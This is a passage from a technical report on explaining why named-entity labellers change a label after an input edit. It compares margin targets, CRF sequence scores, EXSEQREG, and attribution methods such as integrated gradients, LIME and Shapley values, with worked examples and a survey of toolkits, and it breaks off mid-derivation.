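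Both numbers enter the margin between the old label and the new one, here location minus organisation, which goes from −0.5 to +0.5. Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. The margin also makes the choice between raw scores and log-probabilities irrelevant, because the softmax denominator is the same for both labels:

$$\log p(\mathrm{LOC}) - \log p(\mathrm{ORG}) = P_{i,\mathrm{LOC}} - P_{i,\mathrm{ORG}}$$

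This target corresponds to Miller's "Why P rather than Q?", and the best evidence for it comes from language models. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) asked why GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attributions usually gave the most weight to "from", the word just before the prediction, which explains the "-ing" ending but not the choice of verb. When they asked why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying", "dog" stood out. When they asked why it predicted "barking" rather than "walking", "stop" stood out.

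They then tested this on sentences where a grammatical rule determines which word is the evidence. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, the plural "teenagers" rules out "herself". On both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, attributing the margin identified the decisive word more reliably than attributing a single score, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. For most attribution methods, the advantage was larger when the evidence was further from the predicted word. People who saw the margin-based explanations were also better at guessing which of two words the model preferred.

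The benefit may be smaller for labellers, because Yin and Neubig's argument rests on the tens of thousands of words a language model chooses between, and a labeller has nine labels. But the score of B-LOC also combines evidence that the word belongs to a name, that it starts the name, and that the name is a place. Subtracting the score of B-ORG leaves mostly the last of these. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to text classifiers, which also have few classes, and could show which label a feature supports and against which alternative.

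Normally someone has to choose which alternative label to compare with the prediction. With an edited pair, the two labels to compare are the ones the model predicted before and after the edit. If the model changes its label for a place name from organisation to miscellaneous, both wrong, the margin between those two labels explains the flip. Explaining why the model never chose location requires a different margin.

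### When the flip starts at a neighbouring word

A two-token example shows how a change in one token's score can also change its neighbour's label in a CRF. Token 1 scores 2.0 for B and 1.8 for O, and token 2 scores 1.5 for I and 1.4 for O. The transition scores are +0.5 for B followed by I, 0 for B followed by O, and +0.3 for O followed by O. The model forbids O followed by I, which leaves three possible sequences. An edit then lowers token 1's score for B from 2.0 to 1.4 and changes no other score.

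| Labels | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| B I | 2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = **4.0** | 1.4 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 3.4 |
| O O | 1.8 + 1.4 + 0.3 = 3.5 | 1.8 + 1.4 + 0.3 = **3.5** |
| B O | 2.0 + 1.4 + 0 = 3.4 | 1.4 + 1.4 + 0 = 2.8 |

After the edit, the labeller no longer detects a two-word name. Token 2 changes from I to O, even though its own scores remain 1.5 for I and 1.4 for O. An attribution that compares these scores before and after the edit has a difference of zero to distribute, so it can't explain the label change.

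Token 1's own scores can also mislead. O scores higher than B once B's score drops below 1.8, but the labeller keeps predicting the name until B's score drops below 1.5, because the transition from B to I scores higher than the one from O to O. When B's score is between 1.5 and 1.8, the token's margin has changed sign but its label is still B.

A CRF can also give the probability of a label at one token, by adding up the probabilities of all sequences that have the label there. This target does react to the neighbour. The probability of I at token 2 falls from 46% to 38%. But O was already more probable at token 2 before the edit, at 54%, even though the labeller output I. At token 1, B still has a probability of 58% after the edit, even though the labeller outputs O. Choosing the most probable label at each token would give B O both before and after the edit, so there would be no flip to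 explain. The two methods disagree because B I and B O both count towards B at token 1, whereas the Viterbi algorithm picks the single best sequence.

The margin between the two winning sequences does follow the output. It falls from 4.0 − 3.5 = +0.5 to 3.4 − 3.5 = −0.1. It is also simple to compute for any two label sequences *y* and *y′*:

$$s(X,y) - s(X,y') = \sum_{i:\,y_i \neq y'_i} \bigl(P_{i,y_i} - P_{i,y'_i}\bigr) + c$$

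The sum covers only the tokens where the two sequences differ. The constant *c* collects the transition scores, which are the same in both sentences, as with Hyderabad, so *c* cancels out of the change in the margin. In the example, the whole change of −0.6 comes from token 1, so explaining token 2's flip means finding what lowered the B score of token 1.

If an edit flips the labels of two separate names in a sentence, the margin between the complete label sequences combines both flips. As long as some word between the names has the same label in all the sequences compared, the score difference splits at that word into two independent parts, and each flip can have its own margin.

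### A whole entity as the target

A name of several words can also be a single target. In *AllenNLP Interpret*, Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019) explain each predicted entity separately instead of the entire label sequence. One demonstration repeatedly deletes the least important word as long as the entity's label stays the same. In a sentence with a person, an organisation and a location, "named" was enough context for the person label, "at" for the organisation and "in downtown" for the location. An explanation of the full sequence would have merged these three sets of context words.

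The documentation of AllenNLP's *sentence tagger* gives the example "Mary went to Seattle to visit Microsoft Research". The software makes three copies of the model's predicted labels, one for each entity. Each copy keeps its entity's labels and sets all the others to O. The software then computes the loss, which training minimizes, only on the tokens that are not O. For the "Microsoft Research" copy, the loss therefore measures how confident the model is in its labels for those two words, and the gradient of the loss shows which input words affect that confidence.

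In *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models*, Jain and Wallace (2022) also explain a segment of the output, but they trace it to training examples rather than to words of the input.

The entity's probability has two weaknesses for explaining flips. First, it falls whether the labeller shortens "Microsoft Research", changes its type or drops it, so it doesn't distinguish between these errors. Second, AllenNLP makes a copy of the sentence only for each entity the model predicted. If the edit makes the model miss a name, the edited sentence has no target for that name, and the user has to supply the labels from the original sentence.

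### EXSEQREG

EXSEQREG, which Güngör and colleagues built for sequence labellers from the start, also explains whole entities. They object to an earlier adaptation of LIME, in a 2018 thesis by Villarroya, because it explains each token's label separately, even though the labels within a name depend on each other.

The labeller used with EXSEQREG is a recurrent network with a CRF. It labels Turkish and Finnish text, where word endings carry much of the grammar. It receives every possible grammatical analysis of each word and chooses one while it labels. The features EXSEQREG explains are the morphological tags in these analyses, such as the inessive case, a Finnish ending that means "in". There are 89 such tags for Finnish and 181 for Turkish.

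EXSEQREG starts from a region, the list of positions that belong to one prediction. In a Turkish sentence meaning "She/he had not played at the Ali Sami Yen Stadium yet", the stadium's name is a region of four words. The method removes one morphological tag from all words of the region, runs the labeller, restores the tag and moves on to the next tag.

After each run the method converts token scores into a probability for each entity type. With three types and the IOBES scheme there are 13 labels per word and therefore 13⁴, or 28,561, label sequences for the stadium. EXSEQREG keeps only those that make the whole region one entity of one type, or label all of it O. The score of "location" is the sum of the four token scores for B-LOC, I-LOC, I-LOC and E-LOC, and a softmax over the remaining candidates gives

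$$p(k) = \frac{e^{\mathrm{score}(k)}}{\sum_{k'} e^{\mathrm{score}(k')}}$$

This turns labelling into ordinary classification of a region, but the sum leaves out the CRF's transition scores. In the two-token example, with token 1's B score at 1.6, O O has a higher sum of token scores than B I (3.2 to 3.1), but the labeller still outputs B I because its total is higher once transition scores are included (3.6 to 3.5). EXSEQREG would then explain a prediction that the labeller did not make. Adding the transition scores to each candidate's sum would fix this with almost no extra computation.

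The last step fits a linear model to the changes in probability. For each run, EXSEQREG codes a feature as +1 if it was present and stayed, −1 if it was present and the method removed it, and 0 if the region never had it. LIME codes the last two cases alike. If the matrix *C* holds these codes, with one row per run and a final row for the unaltered sentence, and *d* holds the changes in the probability of one label, ridge regression finds the weights *e* that minimise

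$$\lVert d - Ce \rVert^2 + \lVert e \rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the weights small. Güngör and colleagues illustrate this with an invented sentiment task that has two features, "non-emotional" and "emotional". Removing the first raises the probability of the label "positive" by 0.3, and removing the second lowers it by 0.1. The unaltered sentence adds a change of 0. So

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ -0.1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

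$$e = (C^\top C + I)^{-1} C^\top d = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1 \\ -1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.08 \\ 0.08 \end{pmatrix}$$

The non-emotional feature counts against "positive" and the emotional one counts for it. These signs make sense, but the two weights are equally large even though one removal had three times the effect of the other. With two features, the weights are always equal and opposite. If removing the first feature lowered the probability by 0.1 and removing the second lowered it by 0.3, the weights would be (−0.04, 0.04). The first feature would then seem to count against the label, even though removing it lowered the label's probability.

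This happens because the regression has no constant term. For any number of features, its solution gives each feature a weight of −0.4 times that feature's own change in probability, plus a term shared by all features of the region. In regions with many features, this shared term is close to 0.4 times the average change. The weights therefore rank the features of a region correctly, but a negative weight can just mean that a feature is less helpful than average. The plain probability differences contain the same information and are easier to read.

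### How well EXSEQREG did on Turkish and Finnish

Güngör and colleagues averaged the standardised weights over about 22,000 Turkish and 25,000 Finnish regions and compared the rankings with what is known about the languages. Some rankings fit well, such as the one for Finnish locations, where the inessive case came first and the cases for "out of", "into" and "at" were also in the top seven. In Turkish, the tag "Almost" ranked high for organisations and locations, although it is rare and hardly ever part of the right analysis. Güngör and colleagues suspect that removing it made the labeller favour other wrong analyses that had contained it, so the removal affected more than the feature itself.

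They also compared the Finnish rankings with FiNER, a labeller that uses rules written by linguists, by checking whether the important tags also occur in its rules. Overall precision was 45% and recall 42%. For locations, all seven tags that EXSEQREG picked occur in the rules, but for times only one of eight does. The published totals don't match the five entity types listed, which give 55% precision and 44% recall, and seem to include a sixth type with no matches. A neural network may use different evidence from a linguist's rules, so a mismatch could mean either that the explanation is wrong or that it correctly shows how the model differs from the rules.

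Another comparison used mutual information, which measures how strongly the presence of a tag is associated with the entity type in the data. For each Finnish entity type, three to seven of the ten highest-ranked tags were also in the top ten by mutual information. For Turkish, the overlap was four to six tags. Random lists would share about one tag in Finnish and fewer in Turkish. But mutual information describes the corpus and would be the same for any model, so this overlap supports the plausibility of the explanations more than their faithfulness.

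The most direct test went against the method. Güngör and colleagues deleted one tag at a time from the Finnish data, retrained the labeller, and measured F1 on locations. On average, F1 was lower after deleting one of eight randomly chosen middle-ranked tags than after deleting either of the two top-ranked tags, which should have hurt most. The differences were 1.3 and 1.1 points. The researchers suggest that other tags which occur alongside the common, top-ranked ones made up for the loss. With only two training runs per deletion, differences this small could also be noise from retraining. A retrained labeller is also a different model, so the test is weak evidence of whether the explanations were true of the original one.

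The most serious limit of EXSEQREG for the flips in this report's examples is that it only removes features inside the entity. In the Hyderabad pair, the edited word is outside the entity, so EXSEQREG could give Hyderabad's features different weights in the two sentences but couldn't give any weight to "minutes" or "hours". Güngör and colleagues acknowledge this limit, along with the treatment of features as independent, and propose removing features to the left and right of the entity in future work. Their conversion of tag sequences into entity types doesn't depend on the restriction, so one can keep it as the target and remove context words instead of morphological tags.

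### Matching the target to the flip

The choices below are based on how the two kinds of output layer calculate their scores, not on an experiment comparing targets on real flips. "Old" and "new" are the labels before and after the edit.

| Kind of flip | Labeller that picks each label separately | Labeller with a CRF |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type, one-word name | Old label minus new label at that word | The same, if the neighbours keep their labels |
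| Wrong type, longer name | Old minus new at each word that flipped, one at a time | Whole name as the old type minus whole name as the new type |
| Wrong boundary | Old minus new at the word that joined or left the name | Old minus new sequence over all words whose label changed |
| Missed or spurious entity | Entity label minus O at each word of the name | Name's labels minus O throughout |

The first column uses a separate margin for each word because such a labeller doesn't add margins across words. A sum could stay positive even when one word's label flips.

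In the last row, the entity type should be the one the model assigns in whichever sentence it finds the name. When the edit replaces a name with a longer or shorter one, the constant *c* differs between the two sentences, because a longer name involves more transitions. The transitions' contribution to the margin should then be reported separately, or the explanation will attribute to the words an effect of the name's length.

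Models without a label for every token need other targets. When GLiNER misses a name, the target is the span's score minus the 0.5 threshold, or minus the winner's score if an overlapping span won. For a prompted language model, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the log-probability of the entire output *y* as a single target:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before piece *t*. For a list of entities, this total mixes the evidence for every name in the list. Suppose two lists differ only in one type, such as "location" or "organisation" after Hyderabad. In the margin between their totals, the terms before that word cancel because both lists share them. The terms after it don't cancel, because their probabilities depend on the type already written. To explain the type alone, the sum should end with the type word.

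## Computing attributions for a single label

Once a target score is chosen, such as the location score minus the organisation score at "Hyderabad", the labeller produces one number *F*(*x*) for each sentence *x*. Attribution methods divide this number among the words. These methods define a word's contribution differently, and they can disagree even about functions simple enough to work out by hand.

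### Leaving out one word at a time

The simplest method hides one word, runs the labeller again and records the difference:

$$a_j = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus j})$$

Here $x_{\setminus j}$ is the sentence without word *j*. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) lists this method as occlusion or leave-one-out. Suppose *F* is −0.5 in the "minutes" sentence, so the label is organisation, and removing "blunder" raises *F* to 1.0. Then "blunder" has an attribution of −1.5, so its presence moves the prediction towards organisation.

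The method fails when words are redundant. If either "costly" or "blunder" is enough on its own to indicate a team, hiding just one of them changes nothing, so both get an attribution of zero.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient needs no removals. The labeller first turns each word into an embedding, a vector of *d* numbers, and one backward pass through the network shows how fast *F* changes as each of these numbers changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, combine the *d* rates into one score per word by adding up their squares:

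$$g_j = \sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{j,k}}\right)^2$$

A sum of squares can't be negative, so this score doesn't show whether a word favours location or organisation. A common alternative, gradient times input, multiplies each rate by the embedding's own value and can keep the sign:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} e_{j,k}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{j,k}}$$

Both versions describe the effect of a tiny change to the embedding. Replacing "minutes" with "hours" is a jump, and the slope at the starting point may say little about where the jump ends. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the problem with a network that has a single input:

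$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the function rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and stays at 1 for larger *x*. At *x* = 2, the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input (2 × 0). Yet the output rose from 0 to 1 between *x* = 0 and *x* = 2, and only *x* can have caused this increase.

Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline *x′*. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

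$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is ½, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in the output. A word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its *d* embedding values.

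The attributions always add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property known as completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Software approximates the integral with an average over a limited number of points. With five evenly spaced points ending at the input, the ReLU example gives 0.8, and with twenty-five it gives 0.96. Such errors can be detected because completeness requires a total of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that the method takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

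The attributions add up to the difference between *F* at the input and *F* at the baseline. *More Than Words* (2021), a paper on explaining text classifiers, equates the sum with the predicted score, which is true only if the baseline scores zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline with a score near zero. When *F* is a margin, that means an input on which the labeller is undecided between the two labels, and a row of mask tokens may not be one. If the margin is +0.3 on the masks and −0.5 at "Hyderabad", the attributions add up to −0.8, and a reader needs to know the +0.3 to interpret them.

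With integrated gradients, the map for the margin "location minus organisation" is exactly the location map minus the organisation map, so software that can explain only one raw score at a time is still usable. The same is true of leave-one-out, Shapley values and signed gradient times input, but not of squared gradients.

### LIME and Shapley values

LIME removes many words at once. It makes copies of the sentence with random words missing, runs the labeller on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results:

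$$\min_{w}\;\sum_{z}\pi(z)\Bigl(F(z) - w_0 - \sum_j w_j z_j\Bigr)^2$$

Each *z* represents a copy of the input, with $z_j = 1$ if the copy keeps word *j* and 0 otherwise. The weight π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the original. The fitted values $w_j$ are the attributions. Güngör and colleagues built EXSEQREG on the same idea.

*Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers* (2021) used 5,000 copies of each sentence to explain a classifier of whole sentences. It also cites an earlier comparison in which LIME beat the other methods but was 1,000 times slower than the attention-based ones.

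Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The words are the players. One adds them to an empty sentence in some order, notes how much *F* changes when word *j* arrives, and averages this over all possible orders. With *N* as the set of all *n* words, the formula is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[F(S\cup\{j\}) - F(S)\bigr]$$

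where *F*(*S*) is the target score when only the words in *S* are present. These attributions add up to the score of the full sentence minus the score with every word absent.

The sum has a term for every subset of the other words, so software usually estimates it. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes SHAP, the main family of estimates, and its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted regression to a sample of subsets. KernelSHAP is very close to LIME. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) explains that LIME weights the copies by a rule of thumb, while SHAP derives the weights from the Shapley formula.

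Sampling adds noise. *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (2020) estimated the values twice for each sentence and measured how far the two results differed. The estimates became stable at about 1,000 samples, and those for BERT were much less stable than those for the other models tested.

For short sentences, Shapley values can easily be computed exactly, without sampling. The twelve tokens of the Syria sentence have 2¹², or 4,096, subsets, fewer than the 5,000 copies in the LIME experiment. A sentence of twenty tokens has more than a million subsets.

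The next table compares four methods on three small functions, with a baseline of 0. The first function is the ReLU example. In the second, either of two words is enough to raise the output to 1. The third, from Sundararajan and colleagues, returns the smaller of two numbers, so both have to be present to raise the output.

| | 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) at *x* = 2 | 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) at (1, 1) | min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 3) |
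|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 1 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Actual change in output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last two methods always account for the whole change, and they still disagree about the third function. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that choosing between the two answers is somewhat subjective. As the second function shows, a word can matter even if its leave-one-out score is zero, a limitation that *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) also points out. A word with a Shapley value of zero can matter too, because it can help in some combinations and hurt equally in others.

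### One map for every token

Each token's label has its own map, and together the maps for a sentence form a square table in which row *i* shows what contributed to the label of token *i*. The table for the Syria sentence has 144 numbers. Methods that hide words fill the whole table without extra runs, but gradient methods require a separate backward pass for each label.

| Twelve-token sentence | One label | All twelve labels |
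|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 13 runs | 13 runs |
| Gradient | 1 run, 1 backward pass | 1 run, 12 backward passes |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 50 runs, 50 backward passes | 50 runs, 600 backward passes |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 5,000 runs | 5,000 runs |
| Exact Shapley values | 4,096 runs | 4,096 runs |

The documentation of Transformers Interpret, a software library, includes a real table of this kind. A BERT labeller trained on CoNLL-2003 reads "We visited Paris last weekend, where Emmanuel Macron lives", and the library applies integrated gradients to each label. It splits "Macron" into the pieces "macro" and "n". These are the scores for the most relevant columns:

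| Label explained | visited | Paris | where | Emmanuel | macro | n | lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris", B-LOC | 0.33 | **0.91** | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| "Emmanuel", B-PER | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.34 | **0.88** | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| "macro", I-PER | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.74 | **0.38** | −0.26 | 0.21 |
| "n", I-PER | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.41 | **−0.21** | 0.09 |

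Bold marks the labelled token's contribution to its own label. For "Paris", this is 48% of the row's total, ignoring signs. A large share is expected because *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (2020) found that labellers perform well mainly because they recognise certain words as names of a type, and less because of context. But this large share makes context edits harder to diagnose. If the darkest shade represents 0.91, "visited" looks faint even though it is by far the most important context word.

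One remedy is to leave the labelled word out of the heat map and rescale the rest. Another is to keep the name in place in every altered copy, so that the method divides only the effect of the context. The scores then show only how the context affects the label of this particular name, which is the relevant question when "minutes" becomes "hours". Using the margin between two entity types as the target should also reduce the labelled word's share.

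### From subwords to words

In the third row, the scores for the two pieces of "Macron" have opposite signs, so the word's importance depends on how one combines them. For gradient methods, Interpreto's API can take the mean, maximum, minimum, sum or "signed max". The sum is 0.12, which makes "Macron" the fifth most important of the sentence's eleven words and punctuation marks for its own label. The maximum of 0.38 ranks it second, the mean of 0.06 ranks it eighth, and the minimum of −0.26 ranks it last.

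The sum is the best choice for integrated gradients because it is the only one of the five that preserves completeness. The mean also makes a name look less important the more pieces it has, which would distort a comparison between "Syria" and a rarer name that the model splits into four.

Adding up the scores of a word's pieces is less safe with leave-one-out. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* notes that most methods have no standard way to combine the scores of several tokens, since the usefulness of one may depend on another. If "Macron" is split into "macro" and "n", hiding only "n" leaves a different word, so the score doesn't measure what half of "Macron" contributes. Hiding all the pieces together is better. Shapley values allow this too, because a player can be a group of tokens, such as a word or a name of several words.

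### What it means for a word to be absent

Every method here except the plain gradient and gradient times input needs a substitute for a missing word. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of zeros. According to *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, integrated gradients typically start from mask or padding tokens. *More Than Words* replaces missing words with the token for unknown words. LIME can instead delete the words.

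Deletion causes the most trouble in a labeller. "Hyderabad" is the eighth token of its sentence. Without "second" it becomes the seventh, and a program that still reads the eighth row of label scores will explain the label of "in" instead. Even if the program accounts for the shift, every word after the deleted word has a different position, which can affect the scores of a model like *BERT* regardless of what the deleted word meant. Deletion can also create a new phrase, as when "blunder by Hyderabad" becomes "blunder Hyderabad". The labelled word itself can't be deleted, because then there would be no label to explain.

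Replacing a token with a mask token keeps the number of tokens and their positions the same. BERT and RoBERTa were also pretrained with mask tokens, learning to predict the hidden words. This is an advantage, but it also means the model may partly predict the missing word. A labeller trained only on complete sentences has also not learned to label text full of masks. Models built on word vectors and characters, like Flair's, have no mask token.

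Models are normally set to ignore padding, which fills out short sentences to a common length. If the program keeps that setting, the model can't use the padded position when it processes the other words, so the result is close to deleting the word without shifting the words after it. If the program turns the setting off, the model processes a token it was not trained to use.

With any of these substitutes, *F* can change because the altered sentence is strange as well as because the word is missing. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about Shapley values, which are computed on mixtures of input and baseline that may look like nothing in the training data. The concern applies equally to LIME, and integrated gradients have a similar problem because most points on the straight line between a mask and "minutes" correspond to no word. The baseline can also be a real sentence, such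 as the unedited sentence in the pair, but the attributions then explain why the label changed rather than why the model chose it.

### Experiments on labelling tasks

In 2022 Jain and Wallace observed that there had been comparatively little work on interpreting labellers, and some of what looks like evidence concerns other models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe one of their experiments as entity recognition, but they explain a text classifier, BERT trained to recognise which relations a sentence expresses. Their classifiers reached an F1 of 94.1 on NYT10 (24 relation types, 5,000 test texts) and 87.7 on WebNLG (211 relation types, 703 test texts).

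LAFA, the method of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, starts from the squared gradients of a text. It then finds texts in the dataset that the model represents with similar internal vectors, and raises a word's score if similar words have large gradients in those texts. To test it, they checked whether the words of the related entities got higher scores than the other words. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

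| Method | NYT10 | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.498 | 0.501 |
| Gradient | 0.949 | 0.670 |
| Gradient times input | 0.953 | 0.713 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.948 | 0.663 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies | 0.960 | 0.664 |
| SHAP, zero baseline | 0.805 | 0.670 |
| SHAP, similar texts as baseline | 0.872 | 0.675 |
| LAFA | 0.958 | 0.724 |

LAFA's lead over gradient times input on WebNLG is 0.011, much smaller than the reported spread of about 0.12. The test also rests on the assumption that a relation classifier should rely on the entities. In one of the published examples, LAFA highlights "lived" along with the place names. "Lived" is good evidence for a relation between a person and a place, but the test counts it as a mistake because it isn't part of an entity. The scores therefore measure plausibility and are little help in choosing a method for a labeller.

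LAFA could also blur the difference between the maps for a sentence and its edited copy. The two probably have nearly the same neighbours, so the method would add nearly the same amount to both maps. A score that comes partly from other sentences also no longer measures only the word's effect on this prediction, although Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that borrowing from similar texts doesn't harm faithfulness because the model trained on the same data.

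*Explanation-Guided Medical Named Entity Recognition with Stability and Boundary Awareness* applied LIME and SHAP to entity labelling in 1,219 Chinese texts about eczema, which contain 5,521 entities of 13 types. Of the attribution inside an entity, 63% fell on its first and last tokens with LIME and 68% with SHAP. The average weight of these boundary tokens was also higher than that of the tokens between them, by 0.27 for LIME and 0.50 for SHAP.

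The paper concludes that SHAP is more sensitive to boundaries, but the first measure is hard to interpret because it depends on entity length. Spreading attribution evenly across a three-token entity already puts 67% on the boundary tokens, and in a two-token entity the figure is always 100%. Neither measure shows that the labeller itself relied on the boundary tokens that much.

### Which toolkits support labellers

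Few of the current libraries handle token classification, the usual name for labelling in software.

| Library | Token classification | Attribution methods |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers Interpret | Yes, marked experimental | Integrated gradients |
| ferret | In the task documentation, not in the README | Gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP |
| Interpreto | No, only text classification and generation | Ten, including all the methods above |
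| EvalxNLP | No, only text classification | Eight, including LIME and SHAP |

ferret's status is unclear. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, list token classification among their future plans. ferret's *Tasks Documentation* now has an example that explains the label I-LOC at "York" in "My name is John and I live in New York". The project's README, however, has no such example and places its new interface for other tasks on a separate development branch, so users should check that the version they install includes it. EvalxNLP, which Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, present as a tool for comparing explanation methods, has only classification datasets built in.

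Transformers Interpret works on labellers today but is poorly suited to comparing two sentences. In each row of its published example, the squares of the scores add up to 1, so the library must rescale every map to the same length. If an edit halved every word's contribution, the map would look the same. The example also gives scores only for the label that the model predicted for each token. To explain the margin between location and organisation for "Paris", one would need to subtract one label's unscaled map from the other's.

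The most flexible approach is to write a short function that returns the chosen margin and pass it to a general library such as Captum, which Transformers Interpret is built on. This also works for a CRF, where the function can return the difference between two sequence scores.

### What one map says about a flip

Suppose the margin at "Hyderabad" in the "hours" sentence is +0.5, so the label is location, and the margin is 0 for a baseline with every token masked. The attributions might be +1.6 for "Hyderabad", −1.5 for "blunder", +0.5 for "hours" and −0.1 for everything else combined. The attribution for "blunder" is three times as large as the one for "hours", ignoring sign. But if "mistake" replaces "blunder" and contributes −1.4, the margin rises to +0.6 and the label stays the same. If "minutes" replaces "hours" and contributes −0.5, the margin falls to −0.5 and the label changes.

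The attribution of "blunder" is large because the model treats it very differently from a mask. Whether an edit flips the label depends on how differently the model treats the old word and the new one, and on how close the margin was to zero. If the model treats "minutes" just like a mask, "minutes" has an attribution of zero, even though changing it to "hours" could still flip the label.

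## Attributing the change instead of the prediction

An attribution map for one sentence compares each word with a baseline such as a mask. A flip is a change in the prediction between two sentences, so explaining it requires comparing the two. One way is to compute a map for each sentence and subtract one from the other. Another is to divide the change in the margin, *F*(edited) − *F*(original), among the words directly. The two methods can give completely different attributions to the words that the edit did not change.

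### Subtracting two maps

Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) present *Inseq*, a toolkit for explaining models that generate text, which includes a function for subtracting one attribution map from another. They demonstrate it on a translation error, where a model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch with "leraar" (a male teacher) followed by "zijn" (his). They replaced "leraar" with the gender-neutral "leerkracht" and subtracted the two gradient-times-input maps. For the pronoun "haar" (her), the noun's score was 0.18 higher after the swap and the score of the English word "her" was 0.10 lower. Subtracting maps can therefore give scores to unedited words, which a diagnosis needs.

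However, the scores don't account for the change. For the pronoun they add up to about 0.01, while its probability changed by 0.20. The scores in a gradient-times-input map don't necessarily add up to the output, so the difference between two such maps needn't add up to the change in output. In another test, Sarti and colleagues had a model translate Turkish sentences with a genderless pronoun about 49 occupations, and compared "she" with "he" as the English pronoun. The difference in probability correlated at −0.44 with the share of women in each occupation. No difference in attribution correlated more strongly than 0.23 with that share.

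Integrated gradients solve the problem with the sum. If both maps use the same baseline *x′*, its score cancels:

$$[F(x^{(1)}) - F(x')] - [F(x^{(0)}) - F(x')] = F(x^{(1)}) - F(x^{(0)})$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original sentence and $x^{(1)}$ the edited one. The baseline still affects how the method divides this total among the words. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this with the function *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Let *x*₁ be a context word with the value 1, and let the edit change *x*₂ from 0 to 1, so that the output rises from 0 to 1. With the baseline (0, 0), the map is (0, 0) before the edit and (½, ½) after it, so the subtraction gives each word ½. With the baseline (½, 0), the same model and edit give the context word ¼ and the edited word ¾.

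When a method uses random samples, the difference between the two maps includes the sampling errors of both. If each score has an independent standard error of 0.3, the standard error of their difference is about 0.42. Hiding the same random sets of words in both sentences should reduce this, because part of the error is then the same in both maps and cancels.

### Integrating from one sentence to the other

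Researchers in other fields have also worked on explaining changes in a prediction. In *Delta-XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) found that explanation methods for time series mostly explain each moment's prediction separately, and they adapted 14 of these methods to explain changes. *DeltaSHAP* uses Shapley values to explain why the predicted risk for a hospital patient has changed since the previous prediction.

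*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) is about financial forecasts, but its mathematics also suits edited pairs. Banks predict their credit losses from loan records, economic scenarios and other inputs, and have to explain why this year's forecast differs from last year's. The paper treats the forecasting system as a function whose inputs differ between two runs. A labeller's margin is also such a function, with the original and edited sentences as the inputs to the two runs. The paper reports no experiments, so it shows that the calculations work but not how useful the explanations are in practice.

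Only the input changes in an edited pair. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) distinguishes this case from cases where the model changes as well. If two training runs produce models that label the same sentence differently, explaining the difference therefore requires another analysis.

To divide the change directly, start at the embeddings of the original sentence and move in a straight line to those of the edited one:

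$$x(\alpha) = x^{(0)} + \alpha\,(x^{(1)} - x^{(0)}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

By the chain rule, the margin changes along this line at the rate

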